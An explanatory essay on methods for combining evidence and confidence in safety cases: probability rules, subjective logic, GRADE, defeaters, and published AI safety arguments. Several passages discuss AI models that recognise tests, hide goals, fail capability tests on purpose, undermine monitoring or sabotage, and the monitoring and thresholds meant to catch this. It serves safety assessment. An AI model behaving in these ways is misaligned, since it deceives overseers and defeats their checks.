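Whichever rule the assessor uses, Bloomfield and Rushby have her multiply the result by her confidence in the sideclaim, the stated condition under which the step is sound. Their example is the claim that a piece of software contains no unreachable code. Testing gives 95% confidence in the claim, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 90%. The doubts of 5% and 10% multiply to 0.5%, so the two legs of the argument together give 99.5% confidence. But the assessor is only 90% confident in the sideclaim that the legs are diverse and independent enough, which reduces her overall confidence to about 89.5%.

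Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that a second, different leg of evidence adds little if the assessor has low confidence in the sideclaim that the legs are independent. By their calculation, though, the second leg would then lower overall confidence. Testing alone gave 95%, so a developer could improve its score by deleting the static analysis unless the assessor was at least 95.5% confident that the legs were independent.

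This can't be right. Multiplying by 90% treats the parent claim as false whenever the sideclaim is false. But if the legs are not independent, the worst that can happen is that they overlap completely, and for that case Bloomfield and Rushby have their own lower bound, the maximum rule. It gives 95%. The assessor should therefore average the two possibilities:

0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95% = 99.05%

The combined confidence can never fall below the assessor's confidence in the better leg. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the maximum as a conservative estimate when nobody can justify independence, and they advise assessors to try different assumptions about overlap, though they do neither in this example.

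The multiplication would be correct for a sideclaim that both legs depend on, such as that the code the engineers examined is the code that will run. But testing alone would then give only 95% × 90%, or 85.5%, because it depends on the sideclaim too. Adding the static analysis would raise this to 89.5%, so the second leg would help after all.

In Littlewood and Wright's examples, a favourable leg does lower confidence, because the new result makes a fault behind the old one more likely. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is different because the assessor learns nothing that would make her doubt the tests.

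### Why weak results don't fit

Multiplying the doubts also counts the assessor's earlier belief twice, because Bloomfield and Rushby start from the probability of each claim given its evidence, which already includes that belief. Multiplying the doubts of Littlewood and Wright's two legs would have had the same problem.

Suppose an assessor was 80% confident that the software had no unreachable code before seeing any evidence from testing or static analysis. Testing alone would raise her confidence to 95%, a likelihood ratio of 4.75, and static analysis alone would raise it to 90%, a ratio of 2.25. If the two are conditionally independent, Bayes' rule gives odds of 4 × 4.75 × 2.25, or about 43 to 1, which is 97.7% confidence. Multiplying the doubts, 5% and 10%, gives 99.5% confidence, which leaves less than a quarter of the correct doubt. If she had started at 50% and each method alone had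 still brought her to the same confidence, Bayes' rule would have given 99.4%, almost the same as multiplying the doubts.

The mistake grows with the number of results. Each of the ten weak tests in the running example would, alone, leave the assessor 61.5% confident that the model is trustworthy. Multiplying the ten doubts together gives 99.993% confidence, compared with 99.1% under Bayes' rule. This method also raises confidence when the tests are useless. A test that every model passes leaves her at 50%, but multiplying the doubts from ten such tests gives 99.9%.

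Bloomfield and Rushby would not allow either calculation. They first check how strongly each piece of evidence discriminates between a true claim and a false one, for which they suggest Good's measure, and they calculate confidence only after assessors have judged every subclaim to be true. Nobody should accept a subclaim as true at 61.5% confidence. The assessor therefore has to combine the ten weak tests into a single item, using Bayes' rule and allowing for any shared flaw, and use the resulting probability as her confidence in one subclaim. The single strong result enters the argument in the same way. She therefore settles whether the weak tests together are stronger than the single result before she applies any of the six rules.

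Weighing the evidence can be informative even without an overall figure. Barrett and colleagues considered the safety case for their fictional robotics company too immature for such a figure, but they still report that the proxy tests gave only weak support to the claims that the agent was less stealthy than the best humans and lacked basic awareness of its situation.

### Seven components at 99.3%

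An earlier paper from 2025 tried the older rules on part of an AI safety case. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, took a published template which argues that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Nobody can test a model for kinds of attack that don't exist yet, so the template relies partly on a quick response. It claims that the developer would need at most seven days to detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline. This claim has three subclaims:

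- Monitoring will detect any new kind of attack within one day.
- The developer will update the safety case within five days of the detection.
- The developer will take the model offline within one day of learning that the top claim is false.

Each subclaim has its own evidence and sideclaim. Another sideclaim, that the three activities follow each other without delay, brings the total to seven components. Barrett and colleagues gave these components illustrative probabilities between 60% and 90%. The product of confidences was 17%. The doubts added up to 150%, so the sum-of-doubts rule gave a confidence of zero.

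Barrett and colleagues then worked backwards from a target of 95%. If all seven components are equally certain, each needs about 99.3% under either rule. Under the sum of doubts, seven doubts of about 0.7% add up to 5%. With fifty components, each would need 99.9%. They think even 99.3% would be extremely difficult to reach, especially for forecasts about people. One subclaim depends on whether executives would switch off a profitable model within a day.

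A late response does harm only if somebody uses the model for a new kind of attack in the meantime, so low confidence in the seven-day limit doesn't imply a high probability of harm. The developer can also meet the limit when a subclaim fails. If monitoring takes two days but the update takes only three, the developer still has two days left. Barrett and colleagues notice that time saved on one activity can offset a delay in another, but multiplying confidence in the subclaims doesn't account for this.

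Bloomfield and Rushby later reworked the example without the sideclaim about delays and got about 22%. They say the product is exact here because each subclaim is already conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. It is exact for the probability that all three deadlines are met, but it underestimates the probability of the seven-day claim.

Barrett and colleagues warn that their result depends on the structure of the argument, and that several diverse arguments for one claim might do better. For example, two independent arguments that each gave 91.5% confidence in a component would together give 99.3%. But if there were a 1% chance that both arguments failed together, confidence could not exceed 99%, however strong each argument was.

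The calculation was more useful for comparing doubts than for the total. One doubt was that attackers sometimes go unnoticed for weeks, and another was that managers under pressure might not follow the shutdown procedure. Again with assumed values, resolving the detection doubt would raise confidence from 17% to 25%, while resolving the shutdown doubt would raise it only to 20%. If both would take equal effort, a team with time for one investigation should look at detection first. The sum of doubts can't rank them because it gives a confidence of zero whether or not either doubt is resolved.

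### Language models as the experts

To get the probabilities, Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates separately, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise. Their experts were 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, assigned to 40 roles such as economist or policy analyst. The copies answered for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their estimates fell below 10 percentage points. Copies whose answers changed less between rounds counted more toward the final figure.

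The researchers tested the method on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all of which appeared after the model's training data ended and had known answers. The panel's probabilities were less extreme than those of the human forecasters and, according to Barrett and colleagues, better calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Such a forecaster may still be unable to tell likely events from unlikely ones, since someone who gives every question the same probability can be perfectly calibrated if that probability matches the share of events that happen.

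The panel then estimated how likely eight defeaters in the cyber case were to hold up under investigation. It gave seven of them between 62% and 73%, including the defeater that developers have reasons not to shut a model down. It gave the eighth, that models might scheme and get around fine-tuning, 19%. When the researchers repeated the whole procedure ten times, each estimate had a standard deviation of 4 to 7 percentage points. They did not use the panel for the probabilities in the seven-day example.

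Barrett and colleagues value the method because other people can reproduce it, but a panel made up of copies of one model can reproduce a mistake as reliably as a correct answer. Even different models share many errors, so 50 copies of one model with different job titles are unlikely to provide many independent opinions. Giving more weight to the steadiest copies doesn't help if they are steady because they share a misconception. Barrett and colleagues suggest adding people to the panel, which would at least add some different errors.

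### Keeping ignorance apart from disbelief

Some methods represent a 50% based on balanced evidence differently from a 50% based on no evidence. In Dempster-Shafer theory, an assessor divides her belief between possible answers but can leave part of it uncommitted. She might assign 60% to "safe" and 10% to "unsafe", and leave 30% on "either". Her belief in safety is then 60%, and the plausibility of safety is 90%, which is everything she hasn't assigned to "unsafe".

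Dempster's rule combines two sources by multiplying their assignments, discarding the combinations that contradict each other, and scaling up the rest. This can go badly wrong when the sources disagree. Suppose one engineer is 99% sure that a fault is in the monitor, another is 99% sure that it is in the network, and each gives the remaining 1% to the sandbox. The sandbox is the only answer they both consider possible, so the rule gives it 100%. Researchers have proposed many replacements, and Bloomfield and Rushby take the number of them as a sign that nobody has settled how to apply the theory.

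Subjective logic, which Audun Jøsang developed, uses opinions made up of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. A fourth number, the base rate, is the probability the assessor would give the claim without any evidence. Given *r* favourable and *s* unfavourable observations, the usual conversion is:

belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)

disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

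In subjective logic, an assessor gets an ordinary probability by multiplying the base rate by the uncertainty and adding the result to the belief. With a base rate of 50%, this is the same as starting from a uniform prior, and each opinion corresponds to a Beta distribution. An opinion therefore contains the same information about the amount of evidence as a Bayesian's whole distribution, which is lost if only the average is kept.

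*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a way to apply subjective logic to a whole safety argument. The method attaches an opinion to every claim, item of evidence and assumption. It also attaches a pair of opinions to every step, one on how far the conclusion follows if the premise is true and one on how far it follows if the premise is false. When several sources support the same claim, the assessor fuses their opinions, using cumulative fusion if the sources are independent, averaging fusion if they are dependent, and weighted fusion to take account of how certain each source is.

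Suppose one team reports eight favourable observations and no unfavourable ones, and another reports one of each. In the standard definitions, cumulative fusion adds the observations, and averaging fusion takes their mean. Weighted fusion also takes a mean, but gives more weight to the source with less uncertainty.

| Opinion | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Probability, with a base rate of 50% |
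|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team with eight observations | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 90% |
| The team with two | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Cumulative fusion | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 83% |
| Averaging fusion | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 79% |
| Weighted fusion | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 82% |

Using the wrong kind of fusion matters most when one report copies another. If both teams had reported the same eight favourable observations, averaging would correctly leave the probability at 90%, but cumulative fusion would raise it to 94%.

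Herd and colleagues call two opinions independent if the information behind them doesn't overlap. By that definition, ten deception tests on ten separate sets of transcripts are independent, even if the model recognises all of them as tests. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that safety arguments often violate even this kind of independence, for instance when several measurements come from one dataset, and they leave a systematic treatment to future work. Their worked argument doesn't test the choice of fusion method, because one of the two opinions it fuses contains no evidence and the result is just the other opinion.

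The argument shows how confidence falls with each step. Even with complete belief in all the evidence, belief in the top claim is only 0.86, because the claim depends on three successive steps at 0.95 each. With no evidence, the top claim has an uncertainty of 1, whereas an ordinary calculation might have given a probability that looked like a finding.

Counting observations causes a more serious problem when an assessor compares strong and weak results. If each result counts as one favourable observation, the ten passed tests give a probability of 92% and the clean inspection gives only 67%. The count ignores how much more discriminating the inspection is, and it would also give 92% for ten tests that every model passes. Herd and colleagues let experts set an opinion by judgement where there are no suitable counts, so an assessor could give the inspection appropriate weight. She would first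 have to work out how strong the inspection is, because subjective logic doesn't provide a value for this.

### Counterexamples to twelve methods

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve methods for NASA. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or its relatives, and one used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway found very little evidence that any of these methods gave trustworthy answers.

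In the only experiment, 31 master's students judged example arguments. On a five-point scale, the method's answers differed from a student's by roughly one point, about as much as the students' own answers changed when they judged the same argument again. But the researchers seem to have used the same answers to adjust the method and to test it, and agreement with students doesn't show that the method is right. Of 21 safety experts who watched a presentation on another method, 13 agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, and the rest were neutral. Most of the other papers offered a single example in which the result looked reasonable.

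Graydon and Holloway then changed the examples to see whether the results would still look reasonable. They found counterexamples to nine of the twelve methods. Of the other three papers, two had no worked example, and Graydon and Holloway considered the example in the third unsuitable. Bloomfield and Rushby describe several of the counterexamples and reply to them.

If a claim has twenty subclaims and the assessor has high confidence in nineteen, many methods for combining confidence give the claim high confidence even when the twentieth has almost no support. Bloomfield and Rushby respond that assessors using their method would already have rejected the argument as unsound, because they couldn't have judged the twentieth subclaim to be true.

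This deals with the extreme case. Suppose instead that the weak subclaim has 70% confidence, which a lenient assessor might accept as true, and the other nineteen have 99% each. The average is 97.6%. If the parent claim needs all twenty subclaims and they are independent, its confidence should be 57.8%. An assessor would notice the weak subclaim if she read all twenty figures, but not if she read only the parent's.

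In another counterexample, dividing the argument differently changes the result. If we have 95% confidence in one subclaim and 50% in another, the average is 72.5%. Replacing the first with ten smaller subclaims, also at 95%, raises the average to 90.9% without any new evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, and say that a tenth of a test campaign would deserve less confidence than the whole. A better answer would have been that the objection applies only to unweighted averages, and theirs is weighted by risk. If the first subclaim covers half the risk, its ten parts cover a twentieth each, and the result stays at 72.5%.

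The most damaging counterexample is a Bayesian network in which system safety depends on two hazards and on whether the list of hazards is complete. With 85% confidence that the list is complete, the network gives 89.5% confidence in safety. Raising that 85% to 99.9% gives 90.0%, and lowering it to 0.01% still gives 86.4%. An engineer who was almost certain that the list was incomplete would lose hardly any confidence in the system. Bloomfield and Rushby treat completeness as a sideclaim and multiply by the confidence in it, which gives 76.5%, 89.9% and 0.009% for the same three cases. They blame the network's structure, which its designers applied to every argument regardless of its content.

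Multiplying is reasonable here because an unlisted hazard could defeat the whole case, but it was unreasonable for the independence of two legs. Bloomfield and Rushby's general rule for sideclaims covers both situations, so their two-leg example is a counterexample to the rule, of the kind Graydon and Holloway were looking for.

Graydon and Holloway also wanted controlled experiments or historical studies, not just an absence of counterexamples, before anyone used these methods to decide whether a critical system should go into service. Bloomfield and Rushby explain why their method avoids the known failures, but they don't test whether systems that score well turn out to be safer. They recommend the method as a supplement to logical review and the search for defeaters, mainly for comparing arguments and deciding where more effort would help.

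### When a Bayesian network is worth its cost

A Bayesian network can represent dependence that the six rules leave out, but it needs many more numbers. Diemert, Shortt and Weber describe a method by Hobbs and Lloyd that requires a probability for each item at the bottom of the argument, a number for each link, and a "leakage" value for each parent claim. This is still fewer than a full network requires, where a claim that depends on three yes-or-no facts needs eight probabilities and one that depends on ten needs 1,024.

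Software can't do this work for the assessor by converting the argument into a network, because the argument doesn't record which facts depend on which. Bloomfield and Rushby found that one automatic conversion method copied the argument's structure, so the result had the complexity of a network without the dependencies that would justify it. They recommend using the simple rules by default and a network only for steps whose subclaims depend on each other in complicated ways. Engineers can sometimes avoid a network even for those steps, if they know which kinds of fault each of the two fault-detection methods finds and can show that the kinds differ.

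The simple rules can help an assessor decide whether to build a network. In the unreachable-code example, the two legs give 95% confidence if they overlap completely and 99.5% if they are independent. If the company requires 90%, it can accept the claim in either case without modelling the overlap. If it requires 99%, the decision depends on the overlap, and a network could be worth building. This shortcut fails if a favourable result from one leg is a reason to doubt the other, as in Littlewood and Wright's examples. An assessor who suspects this needs a network even when both simple rules give the same decision.

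The network may be small. For the ten deception tests, she only has to add the shared flaw to the claim and the results, and a 5% chance of that flaw gives the 74.9% calculated earlier. Assigning a separate probability to every possible pattern of ten passes and failures would take over a thousand numbers for each kind of model, and she would have no idea how to choose most of them.

Her confidence depends heavily on the one number she added, the chance of a shared flaw. If that chance were 1%, her confidence would be 91%, and if it were 10%, her confidence would be 66%. If the company needs 90% confidence, she has to find out whether the chance is nearer 1% or 5% before she refines any other part of the network.

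## Grading a body of evidence without probabilities

An assessor often has no basis for choosing between a 1% and a 5% chance of a shared flaw. Reviewers in medicine and food safety have the same difficulty and usually judge a body of evidence by published rules instead of probabilities. Engineers have developed another approach, in which a claim gains support as people answer specific reasons to doubt it.

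### GRADE in medicine

According to *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, the most widely adopted way to rate the evidence in medical reviews is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Reviewers collect the studies on one question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes, and give the whole collection one of four grades: high, moderate, low or very low.

The starting grade depends on the design of the studies. In a randomised trial, researchers assign the treatment at random, so the treated and untreated groups should be alike in other ways, and the evidence starts at high. In an observational study, researchers record what happens to people who got the treatment for reasons other than chance, such as a doctor's advice. Those people may have been healthier to begin with, so the evidence starts at low.

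Reviewers can then lower the grade for any of five reasons:

- The studies have a risk of bias, for instance because many patients dropped out.
- Their results are inconsistent.
- They concern different patients, treatments or outcomes from the ones in question.
- They are too small to give a precise estimate.
- Researchers probably left some unfavourable results unpublished.

Reviewers can raise the grade if the effect is large, if bigger doses have bigger effects, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect. The last reason would apply if doctors gave a drug mainly to their sickest patients and those patients still did better than the rest.

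The number of studies is not among the listed reasons for raising or lowering a rating. *Efficacy and Safety of Carpal Tunnel Release in Patients Aged 70 Years*, a 2026 review of wrist surgery, relied entirely on observational studies, so the evidence for every outcome started at low certainty. The review's rules allowed a rating to go up a level if the effect was consistent and at least twice the threshold for a difference that matters to patients, but not because many surgeons had published similar results.

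More studies of the same design reduce random error but not the bias that the design allows. Suppose a drug does nothing, but the people who choose to take it are healthier, so their death rate is 5 percentage points lower. Fifty small studies would estimate this gap more precisely than one, but a reader could still mistake it for an effect of the drug.

Extra studies can reverse a downgrade. *Dietary mycotoxin exposure and human health risks*, a plan for a review of fungal toxins in food, lowers the grade of the evidence if the studies have too few participants. More studies could supply enough participants, but that would only raise observational evidence from very low back to low.

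Observational evidence can rise above a low grade only if bias can't easily explain the result. The evidence in people that smoking causes lung cancer is observational, because assigning people to smoke would be unethical. But smokers have many times the risk of non-smokers, and the risk rises with the number of cigarettes. These are two of the reasons for raising a grade, and together they are enough to take the evidence from low to high.

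If a regulator adapted GRADE to the running example, the clean inspection might start at high and the deception tests at low, and ten passes would stay at low. She would in effect be assuming that the tests share their main error. This is a good rule if they do, but it underrates ten tests with independent errors, which together were as strong as the inspection. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* notes that medical researchers have also questioned starting randomised trials above all other studies. A single trial has a small advantage over several, because it can't lose a grade for inconsistency between trials.

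### Lines of evidence in food safety

The European Food Safety Authority, which advises the European Union on risks in food, published guidance on weighing evidence in 2017. It has to combine evidence of very different kinds, since researchers can rarely run randomised trials of substances they suspect are harmful. The guidance divides an assessment into three steps:

1. Assessors assemble the relevant evidence and group it into lines of evidence, each containing studies of a similar type.
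2. They weigh each line by its reliability (how far its information is correct) and its relevance (how much it would contribute to the answer if it were fully correct).
3. They integrate the lines, checking whether they are consistent and judging how well the evidence as a whole supports each possible answer.

Suppose we want to know whether a sweetener damages the liver, and we have ten experiments on liver cells and one long feeding study in rats. The ten cell experiments form one line of evidence. An eleventh might make that line more reliable but no more relevant, because cells in a dish don't digest food. The rat study forms a second line. If it agrees with the first, it supports the conclusion more than another cell experiment would, because the two methods have different weaknesses.

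The guidance leaves the method of weighing open, from expert judgement to statistical models, and doesn't specify how much a second line of evidence should add. It therefore suits mixed evidence better than GRADE does, but its results are less predictable. One panel might treat the ten deception tests as a single line, while another might separate the tests about code from those about money. Like Karnofsky's cluster thinking, the guidance leaves open whether to count related results together or separately.

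### Why counting favourable studies fails

A reviewer could avoid these judgements by counting the studies for and against a claim, but this method, called vote counting, can give the wrong answer. Suppose a drug works, but each of ten small trials has only a 30% chance of detecting the effect. If the drug did nothing, each trial would still have a 5% chance of reporting an effect by accident. If three trials report an effect and seven don't, the reviewer concludes that the drug doesn't work. But this three-to-seven split is about 25 times as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't.

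Running more trials of the same size makes the count more misleading. If the drug works, the chance that most of the trials detect the effect is about 5% with ten trials and close to zero with a hundred.

A reviewer who follows GRADE looks at the estimated effects instead. Under the plan for the fungal toxins review, results are inconsistent if their ranges of plausible values hardly overlap or their estimates vary widely. The ranges from seven small trials that missed an effect can easily overlap with the ranges from three that found it.

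Counting can also make a dangerous system look safe. Suppose a model passes nine tests that every model passes, and fails one that a trustworthy model would almost never fail. The count is nine to one in favour of trusting it, although only the failure helps distinguish trustworthy models from untrustworthy ones.

### Removing reasons for doubt

In 1620 Francis Bacon proposed supporting a theory by refuting the reasons why it might be false. L. Jonathan Cohen, the philosopher who devised the rodeo example, developed this idea into what he called Baconian probability. If an assessor has listed eight reasons to doubt a claim and removed four, the claim's Baconian probability is 4 out of 8. The score can't be reduced like a fraction, because 2 out of 4 leaves two doubts, while 1 out of 2 leaves one. A score of 0 out of 8 means that the assessor has not yet removed any doubts, not that the claim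 is false.

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012) applied this method to engineering in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*. They look for three kinds of defeater. In their later example, someone argues that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim (Tweety is a penguin), an undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence (Tweety is really a bat), and an undercutting defeater casts doubt on the inference from the evidence to the claim (Tweety is too young to fly).

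Their 2012 example is a program with four blocks of code. The claim is that no block contains an error that makes every run through it fail. Each block has one rebutting defeater. Engineers run one test, which passes through three of the blocks without failing and so removes three of these defeaters. A proof removes an undercutting defeater, that the claim could be false even if all the blocks ran successfully. One rebutting defeater remains, along with three undermining defeaters: the engineers may have misjudged whether the test succeeded, tested an old version, or misidentified the blocks that ran. The score is 4 out of 8.

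Goodenough and colleagues compare this with ordinary probability. If one block in a thousand contains such an error, the program has a 99.6% chance of containing none before testing and a 99.9% chance after it passes the test. They find their score more informative because it shows what the test achieved and which block is still untested. The likelihood ratio of the pass, about 4, would also show that the test was useful, but not which block is still untested.

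In this method, a passed test adds to the score only once someone identifies a doubt, or defeater, that the test removes. Once one result has removed a defeater, more results that address it add nothing. Goodenough and colleagues apply this rule even to statistical testing. If a developer needed 15,000 successful tests to remove a defeater, another 15,000 would not increase the score.

This rule prevents a developer from inflating a case with copies of one test, but it also discards information. With a uniform prior and perfect testing, 15,000 failure-free demands leave a 5% chance that the failure rate is one in 5,000 or higher, and 30,000 leave a 0.25% chance. Goodenough and colleagues have a partial answer, because they suggest stating the required probability in the claim itself. A developer who wanted credit for the extra tests could make a stronger claim, which would have its own defeaters.

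### Every defeater before any number

Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, is stricter, because removing most of a case's defeaters isn't enough for an assessor to accept it. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) call a case "open" until someone has dealt with every defeater. If a defeater is false, it no longer counts against the case, though developers can keep a record of it. If it is true, they must change the system or the argument, or explain why the remaining risk is small enough to accept. Assessors calculate confidence only after every defeater has been dealt with, for instance to decide how much assurance a less critical system needs.

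Their example is an electrician's claim that a new light works. The argument covers the bulb, the switch and the wiring. A reviewer objects that all three may work today and fail next week. This objection shows that the claim was incomplete, so the electrician has to say how long the light should last and provide evidence for it. Assigning a probability to the original claim, even a high one, would not have exposed the omission.

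The final test is whether the argument is indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would change the assessor's judgement. This doesn't require certainty. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) discusses a system that can tolerate two faults. More than two might occur, so engineers consider how likely this is and how much damage it would do, and record whether they accept the risk.

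Assessors still need probability for the doubts that nobody can remove, if only as a rough judgement that a doubt is unlikely to be right. The doubts they accept also add up. If they accept twenty independent doubts, each with a 1% chance of being right, there is an 18% chance that at least one is right.

Assurance 2.0 also tends to favour a few strong results over many weak ones. When a developer offers two alternative arguments for a claim, Bloomfield and colleagues require both to be complete. Otherwise, they say, the developer could finish only the first, leaving assessors who disliked it with no alternative. So every extra argument brings defeaters that can keep the case open, even if the first argument was sufficient.

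### Recording defeaters on cards

Answering every defeater is useful only if later reviewers can see how each one was answered. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and derived sixteen criteria for documenting a defeater. They turned these into a form for recording what the defeater challenges, why it matters, who examined it, when and where it applies, how the team has responded, and whether it is open, mitigated or accepted as a remaining risk.

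One of their cards concerns a drone that combines radar, a camera and radio signals to avoid other aircraft. The safety case assumed that three sources were better than one, but the card describes how poor calibration can make the combined system amplify errors that the sensors share. The proposed response is to stop the camera from pointing too close to the sun, though according to the card, some drones can't do this and a risk of missing other aircraft remains. A reader can see from these details that the response deals with glare but not with poor calibration in general.

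Gohar and colleagues found that some defeaters in earlier work were little more than "Unless it doesn't work." The form discourages such vague entries. Its developers have tried it on two case studies and published twelve more cards, but nobody has yet tested whether it helps reviewers find mistakes. Filling in the form also takes time, which matters if a safety case has hundreds of defeaters.

### The running example as a list of doubts

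Suppose the assessor has both the clean inspection and ten passes from one template, and lists six defeaters to the claim that the model will not covertly act against its operators:

| Defeater | What it threatens | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The model betrays its operators when it gets an ordinary chance | The claim | Ten passes, or the clean inspection |
| The template lets every model pass | The tests | The tests catch a model that someone trained to deceive |
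| The model recognised the tests | The tests | Good behaviour in real use, given similar opportunities |
| The inspection clears every model | The inspection | The inspection catches a model that someone trained to deceive |
| The inspection misses subtle deception | The inspection | The inspection catches a model that deceives subtly |
| The company has changed the model since | Both | A check of the version in use |

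The ten passes can remove only the first defeater. One pass would not be enough, because an untrustworthy model passes half the tests. Eliminative argument has no rule for how many passes are enough, so she has to use her judgement or go back to likelihood ratios. Once she accepts ten as enough, an eleventh pass does not strengthen the argument.

With either the tests or the inspection alone, four defeaters apply and she has removed one. With both, the score is 1 out of 6, which looks worse even though she has more evidence. The tests and the inspection are separate legs, so a fault in the template does not weaken the inspection. But if the company has changed the model, she could lose both legs at once. This defeater deserves attention first and is also the easiest to check, but a count gives it the same importance as the others.

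The list is more useful than the score because it shows her what to do next. For instance, she could test both the template and the inspection on a single model trained to deceive, which might remove two defeaters.

Under Assurance 2.0, she would still have to keep the case open because she couldn't dismiss the possibility that the model recognised the tests, as many models do. If the developer based the argument on the inspection alone, this defeater would no longer apply. She could then accept the risk of subtle deception if the company stood to lose only a week's work, but not if it could lose far more.

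### Missing defeaters and hidden trade-offs

One objection to eliminative argument is that an assessor can remove only the defeaters that somebody has listed. A careless team that lists three defeaters and removes them all therefore scores higher than a careful team that lists twenty and removes seventeen.

An example in *Eliminative Induction*, by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, shows how easily this could happen. The claim is that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. Experts reviewed the design and found no ambiguity, and logs from user trials showed no errors. Two of the six defeaters remain, so the score is 4 out of 6. The users may have been untypical, and so may the conditions of use. If the developer dropped the logs, along with the doubt they were meant to answer, the score would be 2 out of 2, which Goodenough and colleagues call total confidence. They acknowledge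 that they are still investigating how their method should treat arguments with several legs.

They reply that every safety case is open to new doubts, and that theirs at least shows where its developers stopped looking. In the keypad example, they also list the possibility that the designers missed a relevant error. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise add a claim called "other doubts" when they aren't sure that a list is complete. They suggest asking a separate team to build a countercase, an argument that the system is unsafe, since people with a different viewpoint may find different defeaters. *CoDefeater* (2024) uses two case studies to test how well language models find defeaters. A model could suggest doubts that the team overlooked, although it might miss the same ones as other models.

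These measures improve the search for defeaters but can't show that it is complete. Ord and colleagues use probability to account for this by including the chance that an argument contains an unknown flaw. Their estimate of that chance may be poor, but it can at least be larger for a hurried review than for a careful one, whereas an entry called "other doubts" counts as a single defeater in both cases.

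The developer may also leave defeaters out deliberately. Gohar and colleagues call this defeater hacking, and warn that their cards don't prevent it. A team could fill in dozens of cards about minor problems and none about the model recognising when it is being tested. Gohar and colleagues recommend using outside assessors and searching records of past failures.

Another objection is that grades and yes-or-no rules hide trade-offs. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) notes that a defeater without a number either refutes its target or leaves it unchanged. Evidence that makes a defeater much less likely, but not negligible, therefore gets no credit. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* adds that Baconian probability doesn't define how much confidence increases when someone removes a defeater. A developer with time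 to remove either one serious defeater or three trivial ones would score higher by removing the trivial ones.

Goodenough and colleagues admit that defeaters differ in likelihood and importance, but they leave the problem to later work. They advise readers to look at the remaining doubts instead of the score. In the program with four blocks, replacing the list of blocks with a list of the two possible routes through the code would change the score for rebutting defeaters from 3 out of 4 to 1 out of 2, but one doubt would remain either way.

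GRADE has a similar weakness, because two bodies of evidence can both be rated "low" for different reasons. One might consist of small trials with inconsistent results, and the other of large observational studies that agree. GRADE's users reply that they publish the reasons alongside the grade. *Non-randomised evaluations of strategies to increase participant retention in randomised controlled trials*, for instance, uses evidence profiles to make its ratings transparent. It also explains that a lower grade means further research is more likely to change the estimate. A reader who sees the reasons can tell that the first case needs larger trials and the second needs a randomised trial.

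## How published AI safety cases combine their results

Anthropic and OpenAI combine the results in their published safety arguments mainly by judgement. A reader can still tell which results matter most by asking, for each one, what would be left of the argument if it were wrong.

### Anthropic's argument about sabotage

In 2024, Anthropic sketched parts of safety cases for a hypothetical model. Its developers could not rule out that it was able to cause a catastrophe, fail capability tests on purpose, or undermine monitoring. Low scores on tests of dangerous abilities were therefore not enough to show that the model was safe.

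In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models, chiefly Claude Opus 4, would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. It judged this risk to be very low but not negligible. Much of its argument rested on the claims that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without getting caught. Anthropic was moderately confident of each claim but did not think the two were enough, so it also examined the most likely routes to sabotage one by one.

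Serious sabotage requires both the goals and the ability, so it would be reassuring to know that a model lacks either one. Suppose "moderately confident" means 80% confidence in each claim. The chance that both are false is 4% if they are independent and 20% if they are always false together. They might well be false together, because a model with hidden goals would have a reason to hide its abilities too. Examining particular routes to sabotage matters most in that case, since it can show that a capable model with bad aims would still have trouble doing damage.

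METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report. It agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk but disagreed with parts of the argument. This suggests the conclusion didn't depend on every step being right. However, METR's agreement is not independent evidence to the extent that METR relied on what Anthropic showed it.

### OpenAI's list for training

OpenAI's September guidelines call for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the training stage where a model attempts tasks and the developer reinforces whatever scores well. According to thezvi's outline in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the technical part covers alignment, containment and monitoring. The operational part includes written dissents, approval by senior leaders, and the ability to pause a run or return to an earlier version of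 the model.

The outline lists items without indicating how far a good result on one can make up for a poor result on another, or which items the decision depends on most. Some items do imply a rule, though. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist are all on the list of people who approve a run, which suggests that any one of them can stop it. If each had an independent 50% chance of stopping an unsafe run, one such run in eight would get past all three. But they would presumably read the same documentation, and a mistake in it could mislead all of them. The written dissents may help more, because their writers are asked to imagine how the run could go wrong, which is a search for defeaters.

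The closest thing to a numerical rule is a limit on evaluation awareness. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI wants developers to set thresholds for how often a model recognises tests, above which a run can't go ahead. Such a threshold limits a flaw that many results could share, and does so before anyone counts them, but it would miss a model that recognises tests without showing it.

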